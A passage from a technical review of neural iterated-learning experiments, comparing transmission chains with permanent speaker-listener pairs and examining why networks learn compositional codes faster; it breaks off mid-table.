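Their simulations support a slightly weaker claim about sparse data. In 1,000 runs without a bottleneck, most final codes were holistic, but a few highly compositional ones appeared in worlds whose objects shared many features. In 1,000 runs with a bottleneck, highly compositional codes were frequent. However, those worlds also contained more objects, so the bottleneck may not explain the whole difference. A comparison by Brighton and colleagues two years later does not have this problem.

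### One generation of neural iterated learning

Ren and colleagues replaced the single learner with a speaker network and a listener network. Their algorithm starts from a data set $D_1$ of random messages. Generation $i$ then consists of five steps:

1. Reset both networks by giving them fresh random weights.
2. Draw an object and its message at random from $D_i$, the data that the previous speaker left behind, and train the new speaker to produce that message for that object. Repeat this $I_a$ times.
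3. Let the new speaker describe objects to the new listener, and update only the listener. Repeat this $I_b$ times.
4. Let the two networks play the referential game for $I_g$ rounds, and update both.
5. Show the objects to the speaker and save its messages as $D_{i+1}$.

The imitation in step 2 is ordinary supervised learning. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is low when the speaker gives a high probability to its predecessor's message. For a message of two symbols it is

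$$-\log p_A(m\mid x) = -\log p_A(m_1\mid x) - \log p_A(m_2\mid x, m_1)$$

With an alphabet of eight, an untrained speaker gives each symbol a probability of about 1/8. The loss therefore starts near $2\log 8 \approx 4.2$ and reaches zero when the speaker always produces the right message. In imitation, unlike in the game, the speaker sees the correct symbol for every position, so it can learn a code without having to guess correctly by chance.

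The listener never has access to $D_i$. In step 3 it learns the code from the new speaker, including any copying mistakes. When Ren and colleagues left out step 3, topographic similarity began to fall as soon as the game started. They explain that playing with an untrained listener can pull the speaker away from the code it has just learned. This is the co-adaptation that affects permanent pairs.

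Step 4 is the same joint training that permanent pairs undergo. Its main purpose in the chain is to remove ambiguous messages. In the experiment that compared chains with permanent pairs, this step lasted 4,000 rounds in each of 80 generations.

Ren and colleagues expected the average topographic similarity $\rho$ to rise, or at least not to fall, from one data set to the next:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{L}\sim D_{i+1}}\left[\rho(\mathcal{L})\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{L}\sim D_i}\left[\rho(\mathcal{L})\right]$$

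Ren and colleagues attribute the whole gain to imitation. Networks learn structured codes faster, so a speaker that stops training early should have a more regular code than the data it learned from. They acknowledge that this gain is likely, not guaranteed. They also assume that the game and the labelling leave the average unchanged. The assumption about the game is doubtful, since their own test without step 3 showed that playing can reduce structure.

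### What survives a reset

Only messages pass from one generation to the next. The reset deletes all the weights of both networks, including every pattern the old speaker had learned for representing colours and shapes. The new speaker can relearn these patterns only if they appear in the messages.

The old listener produces no data, so it influences later generations only through the changes it caused in the speaker during the game. If the two networks developed an odd habit that worked only because they had adapted to each other, it appears in the next speaker's training data as one more message to learn.

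The messages can also preserve how often a speaker uses different forms for the same object. Suppose a speaker sends "ab" for a blue circle 70% of the time and "ad" otherwise. If the data set contains many messages for each object, the new speaker will see both forms in about those proportions. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, saved 2,000 messages for at most 36 meanings, or about 56 per meaning, so that the data would reflect the speaker's probabilities.

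### Too few examples or too little training

A bottleneck is any limit that stops a learner from copying the earlier language perfectly. The limit was the number of examples in the early simulations, but in the neural algorithm it is mainly the length of training. Ren and colleagues say the speaker labels all the objects in step 5, and they use "weak pre-training" to imitate the effect of sparse data.

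The two limits can overlap. If each imitation step uses one randomly drawn pair, as in the published algorithm, a speaker that trains for 100 steps will miss about 13 of the 64 objects on average, so it has too few examples as well as too little training. After 1,000 steps, the chance of having missed a given object is about 1 in 7 million, and only the limit on training remains.

Guo and colleagues separated the two limits more explicitly. In their game, the speaker describes a bag that contains zero to five objects of each of two types, and the listener picks the bag from 15 candidates. The 2,000 saved messages cover every bag, so, as they point out, their chain has no data bottleneck. They made the imitation phase just long enough for a new speaker to learn a compositional code completely, so a code that takes longer to learn will reach the next generation with errors. They did not train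 the listener separately, so step 3 of the later algorithm is not essential.

Structure grew along the chain when the networks received the two numbers as separate inputs or received pictures of the objects, but not when they received the objects as an unordered collection. Guo and colleagues report only one run for each type of input, although they had seen little variation in earlier trials.

If these results hold, the claim that learners must see only part of the language is false for deep networks. The claim made sense for earlier learners such as Brighton and colleagues' table of associations, which changed by a fixed amount with every observation, so a learner that had observed every pair could reproduce the code. A deep network needs many small updates to learn a message, so it can train on every pair without learning them all. Both kinds of chain combine imperfect copying with a learner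 that fills the gaps by generalising. The copying does not have to be very poor, since Ren and colleagues still obtained a topographic similarity of 0.84 with 8,000 imitation steps per generation.

Limiting the number of examples and limiting the length of training probably affect a code differently. When examples are scarce, the learner misses messages at random, and extra practice cannot recover an arbitrary message it never saw. Short training mostly endangers the messages that are hardest to learn, which more practice can restore. A limit on training therefore acts more directly against irregular messages, but its effect disappears if the learner trains for long enough.

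The condition about structured meanings has held up better. Neither the unordered collections nor the pictures give the network a separate input for each number. The collections led to no structure, but the chain that used pictures developed a fairly regular code. Whether a network can easily extract the parts of the meaning seems to matter more than whether the input presents them separately.

### When frequent meanings escape the grammar

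In the models described so far, every meaning is equally common. In real languages, a few meanings recur constantly, and they often have irregular forms. For example, the common English verb "to be" has the forms "am", "are" and "were", while the rarer verb "to research" is regular. Kirby's 2001 model reproduced this pattern with 25 meanings. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues, July 2026) examined it in a chain of neural networks with a severe shortage of examples.

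Meanings and signals are both strings of 16 bits, so there are 65,536 of each. Each agent has an encoder that turns meanings into signals and a decoder that turns signals back into meanings. A new learner receives 320 meaning-signal pairs from its predecessor, less than 0.5% of the language. It also practises on its own by encoding meanings from a set of 480 and trying to recover them from the resulting signals. The agents do not play a game with each other. When all meanings were equally common, the chains reached a stable, compositional language within about 20 generations.

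De Ponte and colleagues then made some meanings far more common than others by using a Zipf distribution, which is typical of word frequencies. In this distribution, the probability of the meaning with rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r$. With 65,536 meanings, the most common one should appear about 27 times among a learner's 320 examples, and the thousandth most common should appear about once in 36 generations.

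The language as a whole still became compositional and stable by about generation 30, but the signals for the most frequent meanings took longer than the others to follow the grammar. De Ponte and colleagues explain that learners encounter these meanings often enough to memorise their signals whole. A rare signal can survive only if learners can work it out from the grammar. The irregularity was mostly temporary, and even the signals for the most frequent meanings became almost fully regular in the later generations.

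The outcome was very different when De Ponte and colleagues varied how often individual bits were 1 instead of how often whole meanings appeared. The first bit in the ranking was 1 in half of the examples, the second in a quarter, the third in a sixth, and so on down to about 3% for the last. Throughout the 50 generations, learners reproduced their teacher's signal exactly for almost none of the meanings. They expressed the top few bits fairly consistently but had little evidence for how to express a 1 in the lower-ranked bits.

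De Ponte and colleagues conclude that no stable language emerges in this condition, but their measure of stability is strict. A learner that copied each bit independently with 80% accuracy would reproduce only 2.8% of the full signals. The measure also weights all meanings equally, including those with many 1s, which learners almost never encounter. It may therefore underestimate how much of the code the chains passed on.

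In a third set of simulations, De Ponte and colleagues divided each meaning into chunks and made some values of each chunk more common than others. With a single chunk of 16 bits, the most frequent meaning had the least regular signal, the same result as when whole meanings differed in frequency. With chunks of one, two or four bits, the most frequent meanings had the most regular signals.

In these simulations, frequent meanings have irregular signals when they recur as wholes, and usually only for a time. A meaning that is frequent only because its parts are frequent follows the grammar, probably because learners meet those parts in many other combinations, which gives them good evidence for the regular signal.

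By contrast, Sevestre and Dupoux (2025), in *Frequency & Compositionality in Emergent Communication*, found that frequent objects had less structured messages than rare ones in a reconstruction game with about a million objects. They reset the listener between updates of the speaker rather than using a full chain. They also gave the values of each attribute a Zipf distribution, so that some values were more common than others. With six attributes of ten values each, topographic similarity was about 0.28 for objects made up of common values and 0.38 for objects made up of rare ones.

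The two studies measured structure differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. De Ponte and colleagues scored each signal against a single grammar for the whole language. Sevestre and Dupoux computed topographic similarity separately for frequent and rare objects, so each group could score well with its own rules. The number of available messages may also matter. De Ponte and colleagues had exactly as many signals as meanings, so in a fully expressive language, any irregular signal is one that the grammar needs for another meaning. Sevestre and Dupoux's networks could choose from about 10<sup>47</sup> messages, which left plenty of room for exceptions.

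Sevestre and Dupoux also varied the length of training, using a version with three attributes of 100 values each. After 250 iterations, the most frequent objects had clearly less structured messages than the others. After 1,200 iterations, the gap had narrowed and topographic similarity had fallen in all frequency groups, although accuracy had improved. They conclude that limited exposure, rather than frequency itself, pushes networks towards structure. This is consistent with the neural chains, in which a speaker that trains too long also copies the irregularities.

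## Chains and pairs compared in neural experiments

The direct way to test the effect of transmission is to have a chain and a permanent pair play the same game, then compare their codes. The first such comparisons with deep networks, in 2019 and 2020, used very small worlds, and the chains' codes had far more structure than the pairs' codes. Later experiments with larger worlds, images and video found smaller or less consistent differences, and several of them also varied factors other than transmission.

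### Small worlds

Guo and colleagues trained both chains and permanent pairs on their game, in which agents communicate how many of each of two types of object are in a bag. Messages had at most two characters from an alphabet of ten, so a code could use one character for each number. Each generation's game phase was identical to a permanent pair's training and long enough for a pair to reach 100% success.

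The permanent pairs did not develop a compositional code in any of the three input formats. The chain developed one when the networks received the two numbers as separate inputs, and its final table of messages follows an obvious rule. With pictures, the chain's final code was highly regular but had exceptions. In both formats, codes with a topographic similarity above 0.6 became more probable over the generations until they dominated. With unordered collections of objects, the chain did not develop a compositional code either. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the listeners, which in that format learned the pairs' codes faster than a compositional one.

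Guo's (2019) master's thesis on the same project, *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, is less negative about unordered collections. The codes that developed without iterated learning already reflected some of the structure of the meanings and worked for new inputs. Iterated learning raised their topographic similarity further, although a person would not recognise them as compositional. The difference between the input formats may therefore be one of degree, but the published comparison reports only one run per condition, which is too few to tell.

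Ren and colleagues ran their comparison ten times in their world of 64 coloured shapes. Their appendix includes the final code of one permanent pair, with a topographic similarity of 0.23, and the final code of one chain, with 0.93. These are the messages for 16 of the objects:

| | Pair: blue | green | red | yellow | Chain: blue | green | red | yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle | da | df | fa | dh | ab | eb | db | hb |
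| triangle | gc | ff | gg | ge | ae | eb | de | he |
| star | ad | fd | dg | ce | ac | ec | dc | dh |
| capsule | aa | dd | dg | de | ah | eh | hc | hh |

In the chain's code, the first letter stands for the colour and the second for the shape. This rule holds for 61 of the 64 messages. The yellow star and the red capsule each have the other's message, and the green triangle has the same message as the green circle.

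The pair's code has rules too, but each covers only a few of the objects. Six of the eight blue objects have messages that begin with "a", while seven of the eight red objects have messages that end in "g", so colour has no fixed position in the message. Ren and colleagues describe both codes as almost unambiguous, but the pair's has only 44 different messages for the 64 objects, compared with 63 in the chain's. Four of the brown objects share the message "db". Such overlaps only slightly reduce success in a referential game. This pair may be unusual, since Ren and colleagues report many distinct messages under every regime.

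### Replacing the speaker, the listener or both

Ren and colleagues compared four regimes, in which they reset both networks, only the speaker, only the listener, or neither at the start of each generation. All four reached almost perfect success by the end of each generation, but topographic similarity was lowest when they reset neither network.

The regimes differed much more when Ren and colleagues withheld some of the objects from training and then tested the networks on them:

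| Networks reset | 8 objects withheld | 16 withheld | 32 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.102 |
| Listener only | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.116 |
| Speaker only | 0.598 | 0.280 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.847 | 0.755 | 0.558 |

The permanent pairs did little or no better than guessing, which succeeds 6.7% of the time with 15 candidates and 20% with five. The full chain still identified more than half of the new objects after training on only half of the world.

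Resetting the listener alone did not improve held-out accuracy, although it raised topographic similarity. Only the speaker inherits messages in this algorithm, so a speaker that is not reset never has to relearn its code. When the speaker was reset, resetting the listener too raised accuracy substantially, from 0.210 to 0.558 in the hardest test. A listener that is not reset probably pulls each new speaker back towards the old code, including its irregularities.

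Rita and colleagues, by contrast, obtained large gains by resetting only the listener. Timing may explain the difference. They reset the listener after every speaker update, whereas each new listener in Ren and colleagues' experiment had 4,000 rounds of joint training to co-adapt with the speaker.

Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity and held-out accuracy across runs with different amounts of imitation and listener training. Chaabouni and colleagues had found almost no such relationship among permanent pairs, probably because the codes of those pairs differ much less from one another.

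### More messages and more meanings

The example codes come from a world with 64 objects and exactly 64 two-letter messages, so none are spare. Ren and colleagues also tried larger alphabets and longer messages with the same number of objects.

| Alphabet size | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity, two symbols | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
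| Topographic similarity, three symbols | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Held-out accuracy, two symbols | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Held-out accuracy, three symbols | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Permanent pairs had a topographic similarity of about 0.3 and a held-out accuracy of about 15%. The chains still reached a topographic similarity of 0.78 in the largest setting, which allowed 373,248 messages, or almost 6,000 for every object. Spare messages made the codes less regular, but held-out accuracy did not steadily decline, and most differences in accuracy between neighbouring settings were smaller than the variation between runs.

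A larger number of meanings makes the test harder. Perkins (2021), in *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks*, used one world with 1,089 meanings (two attributes with 33 values each) and another with 100,000 (five attributes with ten values each). Every agent has both a sender and a receiver. A student first learns from its teacher's messages for 40% of the training meanings, so this chain limits the number of examples. The student's sender then describes meanings to its own receiver, and both networks train to recover them. When Perkins left out this second stage, almost all meanings ended up with the same message, even when the student never saw duplicate messages.

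Perkins compared chains of five generations with senders and receivers that trained together without a teacher. In half of the runs the sender transmitted discrete symbols, and in the other half the receiver got the sender's probabilities for each symbol. The averages over five runs were:

| Meanings | Channel | Held-out accuracy, no chain | Held-out accuracy, chain | Topographic similarity, no chain | Topographic similarity, chain |
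|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,089 | Probabilities | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1,089 | Discrete symbols | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | Probabilities | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | Discrete symbols | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The chains had higher topographic similarity in every setting, but never more than 0.30. In the larger world, they had lower held-out accuracy than networks without a teacher. Perkins suggests that the senders became more compositional while the receivers' interpretations became less so.

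Channel size is another possible explanation. Messages had six symbols from an alphabet of four, so only 4,096 messages were available for 100,000 meanings. A discrete code that small gets at least one attribute wrong for about 96% of the meanings, which limits the average share of correct attributes to about 81%. The score of 0.97 was therefore possible only because the receiver could use small differences in the sender's probabilities. If students learn from discrete messages, they do not inherit those differences.

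Any discrete code for the larger world also has to be partly degenerate, and topographic similarity can favour codes that leave out an attribute. A chain that drifted towards such a code would have higher topographic similarity and lower accuracy, as Perkins found. The results for the larger world are therefore only weak evidence that transmission increases structure. They are also only weak evidence that it harms generalisation, at least with discrete symbols, because the runs without a teacher varied widely.

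Perkins also tested chains on rendered images of one, two or three coloured objects. The receiver had to find the matching image among five. These chains had three generations and the same total number of training batches as the networks without a teacher.

| Objects per image | Held-out accuracy, no chain | Held-out accuracy, chain | Topographic similarity, no chain | Topographic similarity, chain |
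|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The chains did better than the pairs on every measure, but neither generalised well to images with two or three objects, given that guessing scores 0.20. The single-object test images differed from the training images only in layout, so the high scores on them do not measure generalisation to new combinations.

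Perkins found that the benefit of transmission levelled off after two or three generations. Shorter chains are unlikely to explain the gap between these results and those of Ren and colleagues, whose chains already averaged 0.77 over their first ten generations with the smallest alphabet and two-symbol messages. The larger worlds, longer messages and different training procedure are all possible reasons, but no experiment has varied them one at a time.

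### Resets without inherited messages

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) used simulated videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. The balls have five levels of elasticity and five of friction. A pretrained image network extracts features from each video, and a sender uses them to describe the video in two symbols from an alphabet of five. A receiver reads the messages for two videos and decides which ball is more elastic and which has more friction.

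Kaszyński counts a run as compositional if its PosDis exceeds 0.4. With what the paper calls iterated learning, 43 of 80 runs (54%) passed this threshold. Without it, 20% passed, apparently four of 20 runs. The threshold is lenient because this version of PosDis divides by the highest mutual information, which gives higher scores than the usual division by the entropy.

In Kaszyński's experiment, a sender trains with three receivers at once for 400 epochs (passes through the training data). All three receivers are reset every 40 epochs, but the sender never is. This is not a transmission chain, because no network learns from saved messages. The experiment therefore tests the effect of new receivers, not of inherited messages. It may not isolate even that effect, since Kaszyński does not say whether the runs without resets also had three receivers.

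The resets changed the form of the codes without improving average generalisation. Kaszyński compares a held-out accuracy of 79.3% with resets to 77.7% without them, but the 79.3% covers only the 43 compositional runs. The other 37 runs with resets averaged 75.9%, so all 80 averaged about 77.7%, no better than the runs without resets.

Kaszyński defines an agent as a sender module that sees some of the frames, and lists two agents for the runs described so far. These seem to be one sender for each of the two videos, because each video gets only one two-symbol message and the paper describes another condition listed under two agents as having a single sender. In the conditions with three or four agents, several senders see different frames of the same video, and each contributes two symbols.

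With three agents, all 20 runs were compositional, and with four, all 80 were. Held-out accuracy was about 98% in both cases. All these runs included receiver resets, so they cannot show whether resets are necessary with several senders. On real footage, with ten runs per condition, the share of compositional runs rose from 30% with two agents to 90% with four. Accuracy on both properties together hardly changed, going from 55.0% to 52.8%.

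Kaszyński argues that the number of senders matters, not the capacity of the channel. The main evidence is a control in which a single sender had four symbols and only 35% of runs were compositional. This suggests that doubling one sender's message does not help. But four senders with two symbols each transmit eight symbols, which allows 390,625 messages, compared with 625 in the control. The successful runs therefore had both more senders and more capacity, and the control does not separate the two effects.

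### Visual questions, images and molecules

*Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA* (Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) extends iterated learning from signalling games to visual question answering. One network translates a question such as "Is a square red" into a program, a sequence of operations that serves as the message. A second network assembles small modules in the order the program specifies and uses them to answer the question about an image. In the chain, a new program network imitates its predecessor's programs, and a new module network then learns to use them.

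Vani and colleagues compared the chains with ordinary joint training and gave both a few correct programs, so the chains did not have to invent their structure from nothing. They also tried replacing only one of the two networks, using a small set of images of simple shapes and 20 correct programs.

| Program network | Module network | Accuracy on familiar question types | Accuracy on new question types |
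|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept (ordinary joint training) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Kept | Reset | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Replaced, learns by imitation | Kept | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Replaced, learns by imitation | Reset | 0.95 | 0.86 |

As in Ren and colleagues' experiment, replacing both networks worked best. But the result depended on spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a network's weights can amplify its input. Vani and colleagues applied it during imitation. Without it, the full chain reached only 0.63 on new question types, slightly below the 0.66 from resetting the module network alone. Adding it to ordinary joint training did not help. Imitation seems to have helped only when something besides its short duration also discouraged irregular programs, but with three runs per condition, the results are quite uncertain.

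Resetting the module network took too much computation on CLEVR, a much larger set of questions about rendered scenes, so Vani and colleagues replaced only the program network. With correct programs for 100 of about 700,000 training questions, iterated learning improved accuracy on six of seven kinds of new question for both module designs tested. The largest gain was from 0.66 to 0.87. Replacing only the program network had not helped on the small set of shapes, so which network needs replacing may depend on the task.

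A preliminary test by Vani and colleagues with real photographs gives a rough estimate of how much resetting alone contributes. Accuracy was 45.5% with joint training, 46.9% with repeated resets of most of the module network, and 48.0% with the full chain. Resets without any inherited programs thus account for more than half of the full chain's small gain over joint training.

In the chains in *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, each generation is a single network rather than a speaker and a listener. The new network learns to reproduce its predecessor's internal representation of an image and then trains on the task itself, which is to calculate a number from the colours and size of the objects. Some networks also had a layer that divides the representation into nearly discrete parts, much like the symbols of a message. Iterated learning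 and this layer improved performance on new combinations when used together, but not separately.

When networks predicted the properties of molecules, the discretising layer without iterated learning produced 56% to 76% of the gain from the combined method, across two standard test sets and two network designs. Researchers who introduce a discrete code and a chain at the same time can therefore mistake an effect that comes largely from the code for an effect of transmission.

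Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, changed what one generation passes to the next. They train each new sender until the previous receiver, whose weights stay fixed, reconstructs the same image from the new sender's message as from the old sender's. The new sender can therefore use different symbols to convey the same image.

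Elberg and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images, one with 480,000 combinations of attributes and the other with more than a million. They report higher topographic similarity and more accurate reconstruction than earlier methods with discrete messages. Their experiments extend iterated learning to far more combinations than the 2019 and 2020 studies used. However, the method also makes the receiver attempt a reconstruction after every symbol and rewards new senders for using distinct messages, so the results do not show how much transmission alone contributes.

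### What the comparisons hold constant

Over 80 generations, Ren and colleagues' chains played 320,000 rounds of the game, and their permanent pairs appear to have played as many. The chains also had imitation and listener training. However, no network in a full chain plays more than 4,000 rounds before the next reset. This could be an advantage, because Ren and colleagues observed that topographic similarity rises early in training even without resets. Comparing the chains with a pair stopped at its best point would be fairer than using a pair trained to the end.

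Perkins's image experiment is a better test in this respect because both regimes had the same total number of batches. The chains still did better. Equal training can also overturn a result. In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) re-examined a method that improves image classifiers by repeatedly resetting part of the network. An ordinary classifier trained for the same total time generalised better than the one with resets.

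None of the comparisons gave permanent pairs the same amount of supervised practice on their own saved messages. In a chain, imitation repeatedly shows the speaker one correct message for each object, which might make a code more consistent even without a reset. Testing pairs that pause to imitate their own messages would show how much of the chain's benefit comes from this practice.

Unequal tuning is less of a concern in Ren and colleagues' setup, because nine of the ten imitation lengths they tried, from 100 to 8,000 steps, gave a final topographic similarity above 0.7. However, they did not do a comparable search for better settings for the pairs. Rita and colleagues' later results with permanent listeners show how much such a search can matter.

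The remaining problem is to separate the effect of transmission from that of resetting the networks. With only 100 steps of imitation, Ren and colleagues' speakers inherited very little, and the final topographic similarity was 0.20, about the same as a pair's. This suggests that resetting both networks is not enough to raise topographic similarity if nearly everything they learned is lost. But these chains also succeeded in only 29% of their games over the last ten generations, so their low score may reflect unfinished learning.

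Resetting a network could also favour structure without any messages passing between generations. Zhou and colleagues trained a speaker on 32 objects, half with compositional messages and half with scrambled ones. Once it had learned both, they erased or randomised some of its weights. Every form of damage they tried destroyed more of the scrambled messages than of the compositional ones. They regard iterated learning as one case of a general process in which a network selectively forgets and relearns. On this view, a speaker that kept some of its old weights might do as well as one that started fresh and learned from its predecessor's messages.

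The most informative control would compare two chains that have identical resets, listener training and game rounds, and differ only in how faithfully the code passes to the next speaker. Each new speaker would imitate messages for half of the objects in one chain and for all of them in the other. All speakers would train for the same number of steps, enough to reproduce every message they saw. If both chains became equally structured, resetting would be sufficient to produce structure. If only the first did, the cause would be the imperfect copying that theories of transmission emphasise. Brighton and colleagues made nearly this comparison in 2005 with much simpler learners, and only the chains with missing examples developed structure.

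Ren and colleagues tested longer imitation and found that topographic similarity fell from 0.94 with 2,000 steps to 0.84 with 8,000. This drop is expected if better copying preserves more irregularities. But 0.84 is still far above the 0.3 that permanent pairs reached. Either the speakers were still copying imperfectly after 8,000 steps, or the resets themselves were producing much of the structure.

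## Why networks learn structured codes faster

A transmission chain builds structure only if its copying errors are biased toward structure, since random errors would just make the code noisier. The usual explanation for this bias is that a network learns patterns shared by many messages before it learns the exceptions. A speaker that stops training halfway therefore keeps the regular part of its predecessor's code and loses much of the rest. Ren and colleagues call this a learning-speed advantage. They expected speakers to reproduce a structured code sooner and listeners to understand it from fewer examples.

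### One update and its side effects

The four-object world shows where the advantage could come from. Its compositional code is "aa" for the blue box, "ab" for the blue circle, "ba" for the red box and "bb" for the red circle. The holistic code swaps the messages for the two boxes, so the codes differ only in the first letters of those two messages.

Suppose a speaker computes the first letter directly from the colour and the shape. It has one weight for each combination of an attribute value and a letter. All weights start at zero, so "a" and "b" are equally likely. The speaker now trains on "ab" for the blue circle, with a step size of 1. The update adds 0.5 to the weights that connect "blue" and "circle" to the letter "a", and subtracts 0.5 from those that connect them to "b". This also changes the first letter of every other object that is blue or a circle:

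| Object | Probability of "a" | Correct first letter, compositional | Its probability | Correct first letter, holistic | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | 0.88 | a | 0.88 | a | 0.88 |
| blue box | 0.73 | a | 0.73 | b | 0.27 |
| red circle | 0.73 | b | 0.27 | b | 0.27 |
| red box | 0.50 | b | 0.50 | a | 0.50 |

The update helps the blue box in the compositional code but hurts it in the holistic code, and it hurts the red circle in both. The chance of getting all four first letters right starts at 6.3% for both codes, then rises to 8.7% for the compositional code and falls to 3.2% for the holistic one. Ren and colleagues make the same argument without numbers.

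Every object has two neighbours that share one attribute with it, and training on each neighbour affects both of the object's letters. Each object therefore gets four side effects, each of which helps if the neighbour has the same letter in that position and hurts if it doesn't.

| Code | Helpful side effects per object | Harmful side effects per object |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate | 4 | 0 |
| Compositional | 2 | 2 |
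| Holistic | 1 | 3 |

For the first letter of the holistic code, the examples of both neighbours push the speaker towards the wrong answer, and in this simple speaker their combined effect exactly cancels what the object's own example teaches. The rule for that letter is an "exclusive or" (the letter is "a" if the object is blue or a box, but not both), which no network without a hidden layer can learn. Deeper networks can learn it, but they first have to develop a response to particular combinations of colour and shape.

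Listeners benefit in a similar way. A listener that learns "ab" for the blue circle will also lean towards blue objects when it receives "aa". This is correct in the compositional code, but in the holistic code "aa" means the red box.

### Learning all 256 languages

Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, tests this explanation on all 256 languages in the four-object world. Ren trained a network on each language from the same starting weights and measured learning time by the area under the learning curve. The four fully degenerate languages were the fastest to learn, and the compositional languages were faster than the holistic ones, as expected from their side effects. Ren overstates the case by describing all the side effects in a compositional code as helpful, since half of them are harmful in the count above. The explanation only requires a compositional code to have fewer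 harmful side effects than a holistic one.

Ren connects learning speed with simplicity, measured by the number of bits needed to write down a language's rules. *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that compositional codes have the shortest descriptions of all unambiguous codes. In the 64-object world, for example, picking out one of the 3.3 billion compositional codes takes about 32 bits, whereas picking out one of the 10<sup>89</sup> unambiguous codes takes about 296.

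The thesis compares description length with learning time in sixteen settings, which combine different inputs, networks, loss functions and optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes). In all twelve settings with plain feedforward networks, languages with longer descriptions took longer to learn, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.69. The other four settings used a small ResNet, a common type of image network. With ordinary gradient descent, the correlation was 0.67 for a cross-entropy loss but close to zero for a squared-error loss. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, the correlations were negative, at −0.51 and −0.29. The preference for simple codes is common but not universal, and it can depend on the optimiser.

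These correlations are also weaker evidence about compositional codes than their size suggests, because 232 of the 256 languages are ambiguous and the correlations mostly reflect differences among those 232. Comparing the eight compositional languages directly with the sixteen holistic ones is more relevant.

### New learners and fixed languages

Ren and colleagues ran a similar test in 2020 with 64 objects. They trained newly initialised speakers and listeners on fixed languages, without any game or later generations. One language was perfectly compositional, and another used the same messages in a shuffled order and had a topographic similarity of 0.21. The rest came from intermediate stages of a chain. Speakers and listeners both learned the more structured languages faster. A complete shuffle of 64 messages should score close to zero, so the shuffled language probably kept some of the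 original order, in which case the test understates the advantage of structure.

Conklin points out in *Information Structure in Mappings* that a fixed language is easier to learn than a partner's code, which changes at every step of joint training. Tests in which a network learns a fixed language therefore resemble the imitation phase of iterated learning more than the communication game between paired agents.

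Galke and colleagues (2024) used ten languages that groups of people had invented in an earlier communication experiment to describe four shapes moving in different directions. The languages' topographic similarity ranged from 0.09 to 0.85. The researchers trained 100 recurrent networks on each language, using 23 labelled scenes, and tested them on those scenes and 13 new ones.

The networks reproduced the more structured languages better, but this advantage shrank with training. By round 60 of 100, they had learned every language fairly well, with an average similarity of at least 0.8 between their labels and the correct ones. On new scenes, however, the advantage grew with training. Networks that had learned a structured language extended its patterns more systematically, and different networks chose more similar labels for the same new scene. In a chain of learners, such agreement would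 help preserve a code even when learners see only part of it.

Early in training, languages with low to medium structure were often ahead of the most structured ones in both memorisation and generalisation. Galke and colleagues suggest that the less structured languages were simpler because they left out some distinctions. One of them marked diagonal movement but not its direction. This fits the thesis's finding that degenerate codes are the easiest to learn.

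Galke and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, a large language model from 2022, by putting the 23 labelled scenes in its prompt. When the language was more structured, the model labelled new scenes more systematically, and its errors in reproducing known labels were closer to the correct labels. These results support an advantage in generalisation. They provide little evidence about the speed of learning by gradient descent, because the model's weights did not change during the test and it could copy known labels from the prompt.

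The evidence from the recurrent networks is also limited because it covers only ten languages. Training 1,000 networks gives precise averages for those languages, but if the structured ones also happened to be easier in some other way, training more networks would not reveal it. Galke and colleagues found a similar pattern in natural languages when they reanalysed data on how well language models inflect unfamiliar words. Accuracy was lower in more irregular languages, with a rank correlation of −0.96.

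### What a half-trained speaker produces

A learner that masters the regular part of a code first can temporarily use a more structured code than the one it is trained on. The simplest example is the holistic code for four objects, which has a topographic similarity of −0.5. Its second letter follows the shape, so a speaker can learn that letter quickly. If the speaker has learned it but still begins every message with "a", it uses "aa" for both boxes and "ab" for both circles. This code has a topographic similarity of +0.5, which will fall back to −0.5 if the speaker learns the holistic code completely.

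Ren and colleagues observed this overshoot with 64 objects. When a speaker learned a language with low topographic similarity, the similarity of its own messages first rose above that of the training data and then fell back to it. If training stops near the peak, the next generation inherits a more regular code.

A higher score can be misleading. In the example, the half-trained speaker scores better partly because it has stopped distinguishing blue from red. Some of the overshoot with 64 objects may also reflect lost distinctions, since topographic similarity does not reliably fall when distinctions are lost. Training in the game then has to restore the missing information. In the example, there are four ways to choose first letters that make the code unambiguous again without changing the second letters. Half of these are compositional, compared with a third of all unambiguous codes in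 this world. Forgetting the irregular letter therefore makes a compositional code more likely, even if the game does not favour one unambiguous code over another.

The overshoot implies that imitation can be too long as well as too short. Ren and colleagues varied its length and reported averages over the first ten and the last ten of 80 generations:

| Imitation steps | Similarity, first ten generations | Similarity, last ten generations | Success rate, last ten generations |
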